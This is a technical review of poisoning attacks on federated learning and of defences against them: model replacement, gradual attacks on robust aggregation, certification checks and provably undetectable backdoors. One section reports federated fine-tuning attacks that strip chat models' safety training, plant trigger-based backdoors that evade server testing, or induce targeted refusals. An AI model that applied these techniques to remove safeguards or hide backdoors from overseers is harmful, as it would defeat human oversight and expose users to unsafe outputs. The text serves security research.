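Suppose one weight is 0.50 and the attacker wants it to be 0.40. The attacker uploads $0.50+40\times(-0.10)=-3.50$. If the other 39 clients leave the weight at 0.50, the average is $(39\times0.50-3.50)/40=0.40$. Doing this for every weight replaces the whole model in one round.

The calculation assumes that honest clients have almost stopped changing the model, as happens near the end of training. Small changes from them would have little effect on the result, which would be about 0.41 if every honest client sent 0.51. Several attackers can also split the boost among themselves, so ten of them would each need a factor of only 4.

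Kim and colleagues tested the replacement step by giving one attacker a ready-made non-robust model. The table compares the model produced by undisturbed federated adversarial training with the model after the attack. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and FakeNewsNet contains news articles converted into lists of numbers.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, no attack → attack | Robust accuracy, no attack → attack |
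|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80.5% → 85.0% | 42.7% → 0.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.5% → 38.9% | 10.6% → 0.4% |
| CelebA | 80.9% → 82.2% | 51.6% → 0.1% |
| FakeNewsNet | 72.8% → 78.6% | 38.0% → 5.6% |

The robust accuracies come from ten-step PGD with a limit on the total size of the change to an input, so they aren't comparable with results that limit the change to 8/255 per pixel. Ten-step PGD is a fairly weak test, so 42.7% may well overstate how robust the CIFAR-10 model originally was.

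Clean accuracy rose on three of the four datasets. Adversarial training had lowered clean accuracy by about five points on CIFAR-10 and FakeNewsNet, and the attack reversed most or all of that drop. This would look like progress to an owner who follows clean accuracy. A sudden rise in clean accuracy late in adversarial training is therefore a good reason to test robustness again, though the attack doesn't always cause a rise, as the CIFAR-100 result shows.

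### Gradual attacks on robust aggregation

An upload of −3.50 stands out when the other clients send about 0.50. Kim and colleagues set the trimmed mean to discard the highest 5% and lowest 5% of values for each weight, or two values at each end with 40 clients. This stopped the one-shot attack. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 42.3% with the trimmed mean and 41.6% with the median, close to the 42.7% without an attack.

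The attackers did better by moving the model a little in every round. They multiplied the boost by a factor $\beta$ below 1 and uploaded $G+\beta\gamma(R-G)$. In the one-weight example, ten attackers who share the boost and use $\beta=0.2$ would each upload 0.42. This value is hard to pick out because it lies between the current value and the target, yet the ten uploads together move the plain average to 0.48 in one round. The model also doesn't have to visibly fail along the way. When Kim and colleagues blended a robust model with an ordinary one in varying proportions, robust accuracy fell gradually and clean accuracy stayed high throughout.

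The next table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 20 rounds of attack. Clean accuracy stayed between 78% and 83% in every case. The last column is for a hybrid defence that combines the trimmed mean with the median.

| Attackers out of 40 | Values trimmed at each end | $\beta$ | Trimmed mean | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.3 | 1.1% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 4 | 0.2 | 12.0% | 22.5% |
| 10 | 4 | 0.3 | 1.0% | 8.1% |
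| 10 | 8 | 0.2 | 12.1% | 23.7% |

Every row has more attackers than values trimmed at each end. Since the attackers all push in the same direction, some of their values always remain after trimming. The table therefore shows what happens when a server underestimates the number of attackers, a realistic mistake, but it doesn't show that trimming fails when the server sets the trimming level correctly. The CIFAR-100 experiment was a fairer test because the server trimmed ten of 50 values at each end against ten attackers. There the attack only partly succeeded, after the attackers had lowered $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.1.

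The median held up much better. The attackers began with $\beta=0.1$ and raised it in steps to 1, but they defeated the median only when they made up more than half of the clients. Smaller groups reduced robustness slightly.

Kim and colleagues nevertheless hesitate to recommend the median because they think it violates clients' privacy by making the server examine individual updates. This is a weak reason to prefer the trimmed mean, since the server also has to compare individual values to decide which to trim. Their hybrid, meant as a compromise, applies the median to five of the network's 21 layers and the trimmed mean to the other 16. They had found that robust and ordinary models differ in those five layers but behave almost identically in most of the network.

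The hybrid raised robust accuracy by 7 to 12 points, but its best result is only a little over half of what the model had before the attack. The hybrid was also tested against the same attackers as the trimmed mean. Attackers who knew about the hybrid might concentrate their changes in the other 16 layers. Removing robustness that way would be difficult if it resides in the five protected layers, but the evidence that it does is mixed. Putting five ordinary layers into the robust CIFAR-10 model cut robust accuracy to 8.3%, but it also cut clean accuracy from 80.5% to 57.2%, so the swap damaged the model overall. The CelebA result is more convincing because robust accuracy fell from 51.6% to 10.1% while clean accuracy fell only from 80.9% to 76.6%.

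A more serious drawback of the median, the rule that best resists ARU, is that it can itself reduce robustness when many clients lack the computing power for adversarial training. Kim and colleagues compared two arrangements with no attackers and about the same total number of adversarial examples. In one, all 40 clients made 40% of their training data adversarial. In the other, only 15 clients could make adversarial examples, so those 15 must have trained on almost nothing else. The second arrangement reduced robustness by 14% with the trimmed mean and by 20% with the median. A likely reason is that the median follows the majority, and 25 of the 40 clients were now sending updates from ordinary training.

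### Which score misleads the owner

Clean accuracy is the misleading score in this attack. It barely moves, or even rises, while robustness disappears.

A robustness score from before the attack also misleads, because it doesn't apply to the model the owner ends up with. The 42.7% was a fair PGD result for the earlier model. One round is enough to replace a model under plain averaging, and 20 rounds were enough against a badly set trimmed mean. An owner who tests every hundred rounds could therefore miss an attack for many rounds, and one who stops testing before the last round could miss it altogether.

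A PGD test on the exact model the owner is about to release would expose ARU. This is much easier than detecting distillation, though the server still needs suitable test data. Because model replacement works with any target model, attackers could in principle use it to install a distilled model under plain averaging, and ordinary PGD would then fail to detect the damage.

### Language models that lose their safety training

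More recent studies have tested a similar attack on language models. Developers give chat models safety training so that they refuse harmful requests. As with robustness, a model can lose this tendency to refuse without getting worse at ordinary tasks, so a test of general ability may not reveal the loss.

In federated fine-tuning, clients usually train a small add-on instead of the whole model. The common method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each large weight matrix and learns a correction to it as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, a client trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

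Malicious clients can undo a chat model's safety training even when less than 1% of its parameters are trainable. In *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Li, Ngai and colleagues (2024) started with four safety-trained chat models. Honest clients trained them on mathematics or medical exam questions, while a minority of malicious clients trained them to comply with harmful requests. The attack succeeded up to 80% of the time.

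Two later studies measured both safety and general helpfulness. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Both had ten clients, three of which took part in each round. The honest clients trained on conversations from the public collections LMSYS-Chat or WildChat. The malicious ones trained on harmful questions paired with harmful answers, taken from a public dataset or generated with another language model. In the table, the safety score comes from MD-Judge, a language model that classifies answers to harmful requests as safe or unsafe. The helpfulness score, out of ten, comes from the first turn of MT-Bench, a standard set of test questions.

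| Model and honest data | Harmful data | Malicious clients | Safety, no attack → attack | Helpfulness, no attack → attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, LMSYS-Chat | Public | 30% | 66.15% → 25.96% | 4.19 → 4.14 |
| Llama 2, LMSYS-Chat | Generated | 30% | 66.15% → 11.35% | 4.19 → 4.19 |
| Llama 2, WildChat | Generated | 30% | 43.27% → 5.78% | 4.75 → 4.40 |
| Llama 3.1, LMSYS-Chat | Public | 20% | 75.77% → 20.77% | 2.72 → 3.18 |
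| Llama 3.1, WildChat | Public | 20% | 53.85% → 10.58% | 4.17 → 3.78 |

As with ARU, safety collapses while helpfulness stays level, falls a little or even rises. But the helpfulness scores start low, and a model that gets 3 or 4 out of 10 may not have much ability left to lose.

The language-model attack is simpler to carry out because the attackers follow the training procedure exactly and falsify only their data, without having to extract or boost anything. Ye and colleagues argue that this also makes them hard to detect. Their updates look like those of honest clients because both teach the model to answer questions in detail, although the attackers use harmful questions.

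In the second row of the table, safety was 11.35% with plain averaging, 13.65% with the median, 9.62% with the trimmed mean and 16.73% with Krum. The three alternatives to plain averaging were unlikely to help much, because each round had only three clients. Krum's own condition allows no attackers in a round that small, and when three of ten clients are malicious, they will have a majority by chance in about 18% of rounds. Larger federations may not solve the problem, since Krum did little better in runs with 50 and 100 clients.

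Tao and colleagues found that a simple classifier can distinguish malicious updates from honest ones. They trained it in advance on labelled examples of both, using only the LoRA changes in the model's first layer. This doesn't contradict Ye and colleagues, who compared updates with one another without labelled examples. With 30% malicious clients, safety was 14.81% under plain averaging and 65.96% under the version of the defence that judges each client's final update.

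The best version reached 77.12%, but it relies on the client's cooperation. Each client trains a second, "shadow" add-on, which the server uses for detection but never adds to the model. A malicious client could presumably train the shadow on harmless data and the real add-on on harmful data. The difference between the versions matters most on another model, Qwen2.5, where the shadow version scored 96.92% and the one that judges the final update scored 56.73%. The classifier was also trained on other samples from the datasets the attackers used. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may transfer poorly to other models and that clients must start from the same random seed as its training data.

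Another option is to repair the model after federated training. Ye and colleagues had the server fine-tune it on 1,000 examples of safe and helpful answers generated by another language model. In the first row of the table, this raised safety from 25.96% to 84.23%, higher than without an attack, and left helpfulness at 4.23. A similar repair by Li and colleagues cut the attack's success rate to below 10% but substantially reduced accuracy on the task the clients were training for. This second result is more relevant to an owner who wants a specialised model, because it measures accuracy on the clients' task rather than helpfulness.

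Malicious clients can also make a model refuse too much. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), they trained on refusals about a chosen subject, such as lawyers or the Democratic Party, and the shared model learned to refuse questions about it. A safety benchmark is poorly suited to detecting this because it contains questions about harmful subjects and counts refusals as successes.

In most of these attacks, asking the finished model harmful questions would reveal the damage, just as PGD reveals ARU. In *Ghost in the Cloud*, Tang, Tang and colleagues designed an attack to evade this test. They assumed that the server rejects updates that reduce performance on the intended task and tests each uploaded model with harmful questions. These checks stop simpler attacks. The attacker therefore trains the model to refuse harmful requests as usual unless they contain a secret trigger. In the 2025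 workshop version, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on Llama 2 and Llama 3, with a detection rate below 5%. The later conference version reports 80% success and 7% detection with a single malicious participant.

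## A server that checks updates with robustness certificates

Running PGD on every new model lets a server detect a loss of robustness, but PGD can miss a weak model whose gradients are masked. In *Certified Federated Adversarial Training*, Zizzo and colleagues added a second test. Before accepting a new model, the server tries to certify the model's answers on a set of images, which means proving that no change to an image within a given budget can alter the answer. They designed the test for rounds in which malicious clients outnumber honest ones, where robust aggregation offers no protection.

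### Rounds with a malicious majority

The guarantees of the median and Krum depend on how many attackers take part in a given round, not on their share of the whole federation. In the 2021 experiments, 175 of 500 clients were malicious and the server drew five clients at random for each round. The median withstands two attackers out of five. An average draw contains 1.75 attackers, but some draws contain more. When the server draws $k$ clients from $N$, of which $f$ are malicious, the chance of drawing exactly $i$ attackers is

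$$P(i)=\frac{\binom{f}{i}\binom{N-f}{k-i}}{\binom{N}{k}}.$$

This gives 18.1% for three attackers, 4.8% for four and 0.5% for five, so attackers have a majority in about 23% of rounds.

Attackers who control a majority of the clients can install a complete model at once. If three of the five clients upload identical parameters, the median of every parameter equals their value, whatever the other two send. The server therefore adopts the distilled model intact, without the mixing of values that protected the trimmed mean in 2020.

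Having fewer attackers mostly delays the problem. With 25 malicious clients out of 500, attackers have a majority in any given round with probability $p$ = 0.104%. The chance of at least one such round in $W$ rounds is $1-(1-p)^W$, which reaches 87.5% after 2,000 rounds. Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, work through this calculation and stress that such a round removes the guarantee but doesn't necessarily ruin the model. For the distillation attack, however, one such round is enough. Krum is more exposed than the median because, with five clients per round, it tolerates only one attacker. Two or more attackers appear in 57% of rounds with 175 malicious clients and in 2.2% with 25.

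Large deployments draw far more than five clients per round. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, report that Google trained a Gboard language model with 6,500 devices per round for 3,000 rounds. Even if 35% of all devices were malicious, a round would contain about 2,275 attackers, give or take a few dozen, and would practically never contain the 3,251 needed for a majority.

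A share of 35% is also far above what Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, consider practical in a system with thousands of clients or more. They put the limit at about 0.1% of clients for an attacker who can only falsify data, and 0.01% for one who controls the software on the devices, since that attacker has to buy or hijack phones and hide them from security services. In a consortium of banks or hospitals, every member normally takes part in every round, so random selection can't raise the attackers' share of a round. The risk is greatest in federations that pick a handful of clients from a few hundred or fewer.

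Attackers can improve their odds by being available more often than honest clients. If malicious clients take part with probability $p_B$ and honest ones with probability $p_H$, Maric and Abbas give the expected share of attackers in a round as

$$\frac{f\,p_B}{f\,p_B+(N-f)\,p_H}.$$

Suppose the 25 malicious clients are always online and the 475 honest ones are online a tenth of the time. Attackers then make up 25/72.5, or 34%, of the clients online on average, about the same share as if 175 of the 500 clients were malicious and all were equally available. Zizzo and colleagues assume that attackers cannot choose when they take part, which is doubtful for phones. Daly and colleagues report that the server in Google's older system was more likely to select devices that were available often or at unpopular times.

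One possible remedy is to aggregate updates from all clients, including those absent from the current round. In *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2025) have the server store a running average of each client's past updates and apply the robust rule to all the stored averages. The attackers' share of the inputs then equals their share of the whole federation. With 20% malicious clients and 10% of clients taking part in each round, the method had the highest accuracy of those compared on CIFAR-10, while existing methods failed. It works best when the stored averages are fairly recent, which is hard to arrange with millions of phones. The results are for ordinary accuracy, so they don't show whether the method would protect adversarial training.

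### Certification with zonotopes

A certifier follows the entire set of permitted images through the network at once, whereas PGD tries altered images one at a time. Zizzo and colleagues used DeepZ, a certifier that Singh, Gehr and colleagues introduced in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*. DeepZ describes the set as a zonotope, in which each quantity is a central value plus multiples of "noise symbols" that can each take any value from −1 to 1.

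The 2021 paper illustrates this with a tiny network that has two inputs, each between 0 and 0.5:

$$x_1=0.25+0.25\,e_1,\qquad x_2=0.25+0.25\,e_2 .$$

The first layer computes $2x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$, which gives

$$x_3=0.75+0.5\,e_1+0.25\,e_2,\qquad x_4=0.25\,e_1-0.25\,e_2 .$$

So $x_3$ lies between 0 and 1.5, and $x_4$ between −0.5 and 0.5. The description is exact up to this point, and it also records how the two values depend on each other, because they share the symbols $e_1$ and $e_2$. Two separate ranges would allow $x_3=0$ together with $x_4=0.5$, which no permitted input can produce. The possible pairs form a parallelogram with half the area of the box given by the separate ranges.

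The next step is a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. It leaves $x_3$ unchanged because $x_3$ is never negative. But $x_4$ can have either sign, and a zonotope cannot represent the bend at zero. DeepZ therefore encloses the bent line in the smallest suitable parallelogram. For a value between $l$ and $u$, the rule is

$$x_6=\lambda x_4+\mu+\mu\,e_3,\qquad \lambda=\frac{u}{u-l},\qquad \mu=-\frac{u\,l}{2(u-l)} .$$

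With $l=-0.5$ and $u=0.5$, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and $\mu$ is 0.125, so

$$x_6=0.125+0.125\,e_1-0.125\,e_2+0.125\,e_3 .$$

This allows values from −0.25 to 0.5, although a ReLU never returns a negative number. The new symbol $e_3$ covers the uncertainty.

To extend the example, suppose $x_3$ is the logit of the right class and $x_6$ the logit of the wrong one. The certifier needs to show that $x_6-x_3$ is always negative. It computes

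$$x_6-x_3=-0.625-0.375\,e_1-0.375\,e_2+0.125\,e_3,$$

which can be as high as 0.25, so certification fails. In reality the wrong class never gets the higher logit for any permitted input. A successful certificate is therefore a proof of robustness, but a failed one is not a proof of weakness. Using separate ranges would have been worse still, with a maximum of 0.5.

Every ReLU whose input can have either sign adds a symbol and some imprecision, and a larger budget produces more of these ReLUs. On an MNIST network with 34,688 hidden units, Singh and colleagues certified 97% of 100 test images at a budget of 0.1, 79% at 0.2 and 37% at 0.3. That network had been trained to make certification easier, whereas adversarially trained networks are usually harder to certify. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) explain why in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. Adversarial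 training lowers the loss only on the examples an attack finds, whereas certified training lowers an upper bound on the worst-case loss but often reduces clean accuracy. Zizzo and colleagues kept to adversarial training partly for this reason, and partly because using certified training in a federation was still an open problem in 2021.

They call the certification algorithm "unassailable" because no attack can change an answer that it has correctly certified. This is true of the network as a mathematical object, but Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (*No Soundness in the Real World*, 2025) built networks with hidden faults that depend on the precision or order of a computer's arithmetic. Every certifier they tested, including DeepZ, missed at least some of these faults.

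### Certifiable loss and the acceptance rule

The server computes two numbers from the certifier. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly and that the certifier can certify. It treats a narrow failure and an enormous one alike, so Zizzo and colleagues added a more sensitive measure, the certifiable loss. For an image with true class $y$ it is

$$L=\max\Big(0,\;\max_{q\neq y}\;\overline{z_q-z_y}\Big),$$

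where $z_q$ is the logit of class $q$ and the bar means the highest value that the zonotope allows. In the small example the loss is 0.25. It is zero when the certifier can rule out every wrong class, and it grows with the size of the failure. The server averages it over the certification images.

In each round the server takes the median of the updates and tests the resulting model. Clean accuracy, accuracy under PGD and certified accuracy must each be at least 90% of their value in the previous round, and the certifiable loss may differ from its previous value by at most 10%. If the model fails any of these tests, the server discards the round.

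The server certified the first 1,000 MNIST training images, or the first 100 from CIFAR-10, where certification is slower. It used the next 5,000 images to validate the model. The clients trained on neither set.

### Honest, distilled and backdoored models

The attackers waited until the model was close to convergence and they controlled at least three of the five clients. They then installed either a distilled model or one with a backdoor.

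The backdoor's trigger is a pattern of faint vertical stripes. The attackers trained the model adversarially but also taught it to assign striped images to a class of their choice. The stripes change a pixel by at most 0.1 on MNIST and 6/255 on CIFAR-10, within the budgets of 0.25 and 8/255 that the clients used for adversarial training, so PGD could in principle have found them. In the MNIST test it evidently did not, because the backdoored model scored higher under PGD than the honest one.

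The table compares the three kinds of model. The small budget is 0.1 for MNIST and 1/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | Certified accuracy, small budget | Certifiable loss, small budget | Certified accuracy, training budget | Certifiable loss, training budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, honest | 98.78% | 92.03% | 91.4% | 0.15 | 0% | 33 |
| MNIST, distilled | 97.23% | 95.22% | 0% | 8,500 | 0% | 44,000 |
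| MNIST, backdoored | 98.81% | 94.10% | 0% | 51 | 0% | 202 |
| CIFAR-10, honest | 72.71% | 40.24% | 60% | 0.13 | 0% | 5,400 |
| CIFAR-10, distilled | 78.35% | 44.17% | 0% | 2.1 million | 0% | 370 million |
| CIFAR-10, backdoored | 74.70% | 32.47% | 41% | 1.14 | 0% | 15,000 |

At the small budget, certified accuracy distinguishes every attack from honest training. On MNIST, it was 91.4% for the honest model and zero for the other two. The score is also evidence of robustness, because it proves that no change of up to 0.1 per pixel can fool the honest model on the 914 certified images.

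The proof does not extend to the budget the owner cares about, the 0.25 used in training. Certified accuracy for the honest MNIST model fell to 33.4% at 0.15 and to zero at 0.25. Any model then meets the requirement to keep 90% of the previous certified accuracy, because 90% of zero is zero. Only the certifiable loss still separates the models, at 33 for the honest one, 202 for the backdoored one and 44,000 for the distilled one.

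A loss of 33 does not certify anything either. These tests establish only that the honest model's true robust accuracy at 0.25 lies between zero and the 92.03% measured by PGD. The server learns from the loss that the new model behaves much like the previous one. At the training budget, the check is therefore an anomaly detector. It can flag a sudden replacement, but it would also accept a steady series of weak models if the first one was weak.

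Part of the distilled model's huge loss comes from its oversized logits, because the certifiable loss grows in proportion to them. An attacker could reduce the MNIST loss from 44,000 to about 440 by dividing the last layer's weights and biases by 100, but 440 is still 13 times the honest value. This change would also undo the gradient masking and expose the model to PGD, so the two tests complement each other.

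The case for certification is weaker for the backdoored CIFAR-10 model. Its PGD accuracy was 81% of the honest model's, so the server would have rejected it under the 90% rule without any certificate. At the training budget, its certifiable loss was only about three times the honest model's.

That difference is still well outside the 10% tolerance, but the comparison doesn't show how the rule would work during normal training. Zizzo and colleagues did not report how often it rejects honest rounds. Certifiable loss can change quickly while a model is learning, and the rule as written also rejects a large fall in the loss. On CIFAR-10, where the server certifies only 100 images, losing seven of the 60 certified ones would be enough to discard a round. The rule would be of little use if it also blocked much of the honest training, so its false-alarm rate matters as much as the size of the gaps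 in the table.

### An attacker who knows the certification images

Certification is slow, so the server can check only a limited number of images. Zizzo and colleagues designed an attack to exploit this. They gave the attacker the exact certification images and all the server's other test data. The attacker first trained a distilled model, then tried to keep its gradients masked while adjusting it to match an honest model's certification results on those images.

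The attack worked against a server that checked only certified accuracy at a budget of 0.1. The attacker's model passed the check on the certification images and scored well under PGD, but a rescaled attack with a budget of 0.25 could still fool it on other images. As the attacker had to certify more images, the model became more robust to small changes, including on the rest of the test set. The server would therefore have obtained a fairly robust model at 0.1, although it would have been misled about robustness at 0.25.

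Matching the certifiable loss at 0.25 was much harder. Aiming for that budget directly failed, so the attacker started with a budget of 0.1 and raised it by 0.01 whenever the optimisation succeeded. With 500 certification images, compared with the server's 1,000, the attack stalled and had found no solution after 72 hours. On CIFAR-10, the attack did not produce a working model.

Two variations also failed. When the attacker started from a backdoored model, the adjustment removed the backdoor and left a robust model. When the attacker ran PGD training on the certification images instead of optimising for certification directly, the model classified them correctly but its certification results stayed poor.

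The 72-hour limit is fairly weak evidence because it applies to one optimisation method on 2021 hardware. Attackers also would not have to finish within a single round, since they could start from a copy of the shared model from an earlier round and wait for a favourable draw. The trend towards real robustness is a better argument for the defence. If a model can pass only by becoming robust, more computing power does not help the attacker. But the experiments showed this trend only on one small MNIST network, and Zizzo and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may have enough capacity to meet both of the attacker's goals. A large network could conceivably fit 1,000 known images and stay weak on everything else.

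A simple countermeasure is for the server to keep its certification images secret and change them regularly. The experiments favored the attacker in this respect. An attacker that cannot predict the images has no fixed set to fit, so it must make the model pass on images in general.

### Trusted data and computing time

The server needs many images to be able to change them. In the experiments, it held 6,000 labelled MNIST images or 5,100 from CIFAR-10, all from the same source as the clients' data. A federated server may have no such data, but *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* still assumed in 2025 that it would. The paper suggests that the server might have trusted data from before the federation began, or that a trusted client might temporarily act as the server. Either could work for a group of hospitals. Both would be harder for a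 keyboard app, whose users write in many languages and styles. A check that covers only some of those users would let an attacker weaken the model for the rest.

Computing time also limits this defense. The MNIST network had two convolutional layers and one large fully connected layer, with roughly 4,500 hidden units. The largest network that Singh and colleagues tested had 88,500 hidden units, and DeepZ took an average of 133 seconds per image to certify it at a budget of 0.1. At that speed, the 1,000 images that the acceptance rule requires in every round would take 37 hours to certify one after another. Newer certifiers such as CROWN can handle larger networks. A server could also certify only every hundredth round and return to the last accepted model if the check fails, but it would then lose up to a hundred rounds of honest clients' work.

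### Slow drift

The acceptance rule compares each model only with the one before it. A model that keeps 90% of its robust accuracy in each of ten accepted rounds ends up with $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, of its original robust accuracy. The honest MNIST model's accuracy under PGD would fall from 92% to 32% without breaking the rule. The rule can also accept a certifiable loss that rises gradually. At 10% per round, the loss would take 20 rounds to grow from the honest model's 33 to the backdoored model's 202, and 76 rounds to reach the distilled model's 44,000.

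Zizzo and colleagues rule out attacks that gradually lower the model's performance over several rounds, because they assume that attackers join at random and so cannot coordinate. The assumption is reasonable when attackers are rare. With 25 malicious clients out of 500, it would take about 9,600 rounds on average to get ten with a malicious majority, and the honest rounds in between would probably repair much of the damage. With 175 malicious clients, as in the experiments, it would take only about 43 rounds. Random selection does not prevent coordination in that case, because the attackers can agree in advance to make a small change whenever they have a majority.

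It is unclear whether attackers could reach a distilled model through steps that each pass the check. Gradually reducing robustness is easier. The blended models that Kim and colleagues tested lost robustness smoothly, so a series of acceptable steps probably exists.

A fixed reference would stop the losses from compounding. The server could require 90% of the best accuracy it has accepted so far, which on MNIST would set a floor of about 83% under PGD. It is harder to set a fixed reference for the certifiable loss because that loss also changes in honest training.

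Attackers can also cause drift in rounds where they are a minority. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved this for every aggregation rule that ignores earlier rounds, which includes the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan. For any such rule there are training problems on which the final error stays above a multiple of

$$\frac{\delta\,\sigma^2}{\mu},$$

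where $\delta$ is the share of attackers, $\sigma^2$ the random variation in honest updates and $\mu$ a measure of how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. More training does not remove this error. Honest updates vary from round to round because each client computes them from a small sample of its data. As in the convergence attack on the trimmed mean and Bulyan, attackers can hide small pushes within that variation, and the pushes add up over time.

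Their remedy is momentum, in which each client sends a running average of its updates. Averaging 100 independent updates reduces the random variation to a tenth but doesn't weaken an attacker's steady push, so the push becomes detectable. This works only if the same clients take part many times. Daly and colleagues describe a Gboard training run in which no device could take part more than eight times in 5,000 rounds. Averaging eight updates reduces the variation by a factor of less than three, so an attacker could still hide a considerable push.

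## Proofs that some planted weaknesses cannot be found by testing

A better test could detect each attack described so far. Rescaling the logits exposed the distilled model, and ordinary PGD exposed the model that had lost its robustness. But in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains certain kinds of model can plant a weakness that no efficient test will find, even a test that reads every weight.

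Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for deciding on loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on data it kept back. But the company may have built in a way to get any loan approved by slightly changing the application, such as the last digits of the amount, and it could sell this service to applicants.

### Black-box and white-box undetectability

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms. The first, Backdoor, takes the place of the honest training algorithm and produces a model $\tilde h$ together with a secret key. The second, Activate, uses the key to turn any input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$ that the model classifies differently. With two classes, labelled −1 and 1, this means

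$$\tilde h(x')=-\tilde h(x),\qquad \|x-x'\|\le\gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ is the perturbation budget. If the model classified $x$ correctly, $x'$ is an adversarial example.

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm $A$ can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained model $h$. The difference

$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\big|$$

must be negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of $1/n$ as the security parameter $n$, roughly the length of the key, grows. In the black-box version, $A$ can only submit inputs and see the answers. In the white-box version, it also receives the architecture and all the weights.

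### A backdoor that checks for a signature

The black-box construction works for any model and relies on digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can feasibly sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Signature schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The existence of one-way functions is about the weakest assumption cryptography can make.

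The attacker adds a signature checker that runs alongside the original model $h$. The new model reads each input as a message $w$, a single bit $y$ and a string $s$ where a signature could be:

$$\tilde h(w,y,s)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } s \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y),\\ h(w,y,s) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Ordinary inputs practically never contain a valid signature, so the two models give the same outputs on them. The attacker can sign any input and choose the output by setting $y$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a 512-bit signature and the bit $y$ would fit into the lowest bits of 513 of them, changing no value by more than 1/255.

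PGD would not find these inputs, even though it uses the weights. A tiny change to an unsigned image does not affect the checker's output, so the checker contributes no gradient. The distilled model had the same problem, but rescaling cannot help here, because an attack that found a valid signature would have broken the signature scheme. Even people who have seen many signed images cannot make new ones. Someone who inspects the network's structure may still notice the checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide.

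### A backdoor in the random starting weights

In the white-box construction there is no checker to notice. The attacker runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The construction applies to random Fourier features, a method in which the first layer is random and never trained. Each feature of an input $x$ is

$$\phi_i(x)=\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big),$$

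where $g_i$ is a list of independent draws from a standard bell curve and $b_i$ is a random shift. Training only sets how much each feature counts, and the sign of the weighted sum is the model's answer.

The attacker picks a secret key $k$ and draws each $g_i$ so that $\langle g_i,k\rangle$ is very close to a half-integer, such as 3.5 or −1.5. Adding $k$ to an input shifts the angle of every cosine by about half a turn plus a whole number of turns, which reverses the cosine's sign. For example, a feature at 0.1 turns has the value 0.81. If $\langle g_i,k\rangle$ is 3.5, the feature moves to 3.6 turns, where its value is −0.81. Because every feature changes sign, the weighted sum does too, and the model gives the opposite answer.

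The $g_i$ lie in evenly spaced layers along the direction of $k$, which is why they are called "Gaussian pancakes". To anyone who doesn't know $k$, they look like ordinary draws from a bell curve. Telling the two apart is a form of the continuous learning with errors (CLWE) problem. An efficient solution would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, which cryptographers believe to be hard even for quantum computers. The attacker can even let others inspect the random numbers, because they look honestly generated. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. It relies on the hardness of sparse PCA, the problem of detecting whether random data vary slightly more along a hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates.

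Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the CLWE backdoor with two standard Python libraries. They ran a few standard statistical tests and found no evidence of a difference between backdoored and clean models. These results don't rule out a stronger test that could find one, so the claim of undetectability still depends on the CLWE assumption.

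The key changes only a small share of an input's coordinates, but it changes each of those by about 2, where the entries of $g_i$ have a standard deviation of 1. The result therefore does not carry over directly to settings that limit the change to each pixel, such as to 8/255.

### Why certificates do not escape the result

Suppose a training algorithm always produced perfectly robust models, and an attacker had a white-box undetectable backdoor for it. The attacker could then make a model in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test could distinguish it from a robust one. PGD, AutoAttack and any efficient attack invented later would give both models practically the same score.

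This seems to conflict with certificates, such as those that a server can compute with zonotopes, because a sound certifier never certifies an answer that an attacker can change. The conflict disappears because the certifier must fail on the robust model as well. Let $C(h,x)=1$ mean that the certifier $C$ certifies model $h$ on input $x$. Every input to the backdoored model has an adversarial example, so $C$ never certifies that model. If it certified the honest model with probability $p$, then

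$$\Pr[C(h,x)=1]-\Pr[C(\tilde h,x)=1]=p-0=p,$$

and running the certifier would tell the two models apart with advantage $p$. If the backdoor is undetectable and the certifier is efficient, $p$ must be negligible. The honest model is robust, but no efficient certifier can prove it.

The same argument helps the owner when certification succeeds. In the MNIST experiment by Zizzo and colleagues, a backdoor that worked on every image at a budget of 0.1 would have been detectable, because the certifier succeeded on most images with the honest model. At the larger training budget, the certifier succeeded on no images, so the argument cannot rule out an undetectable backdoor there.

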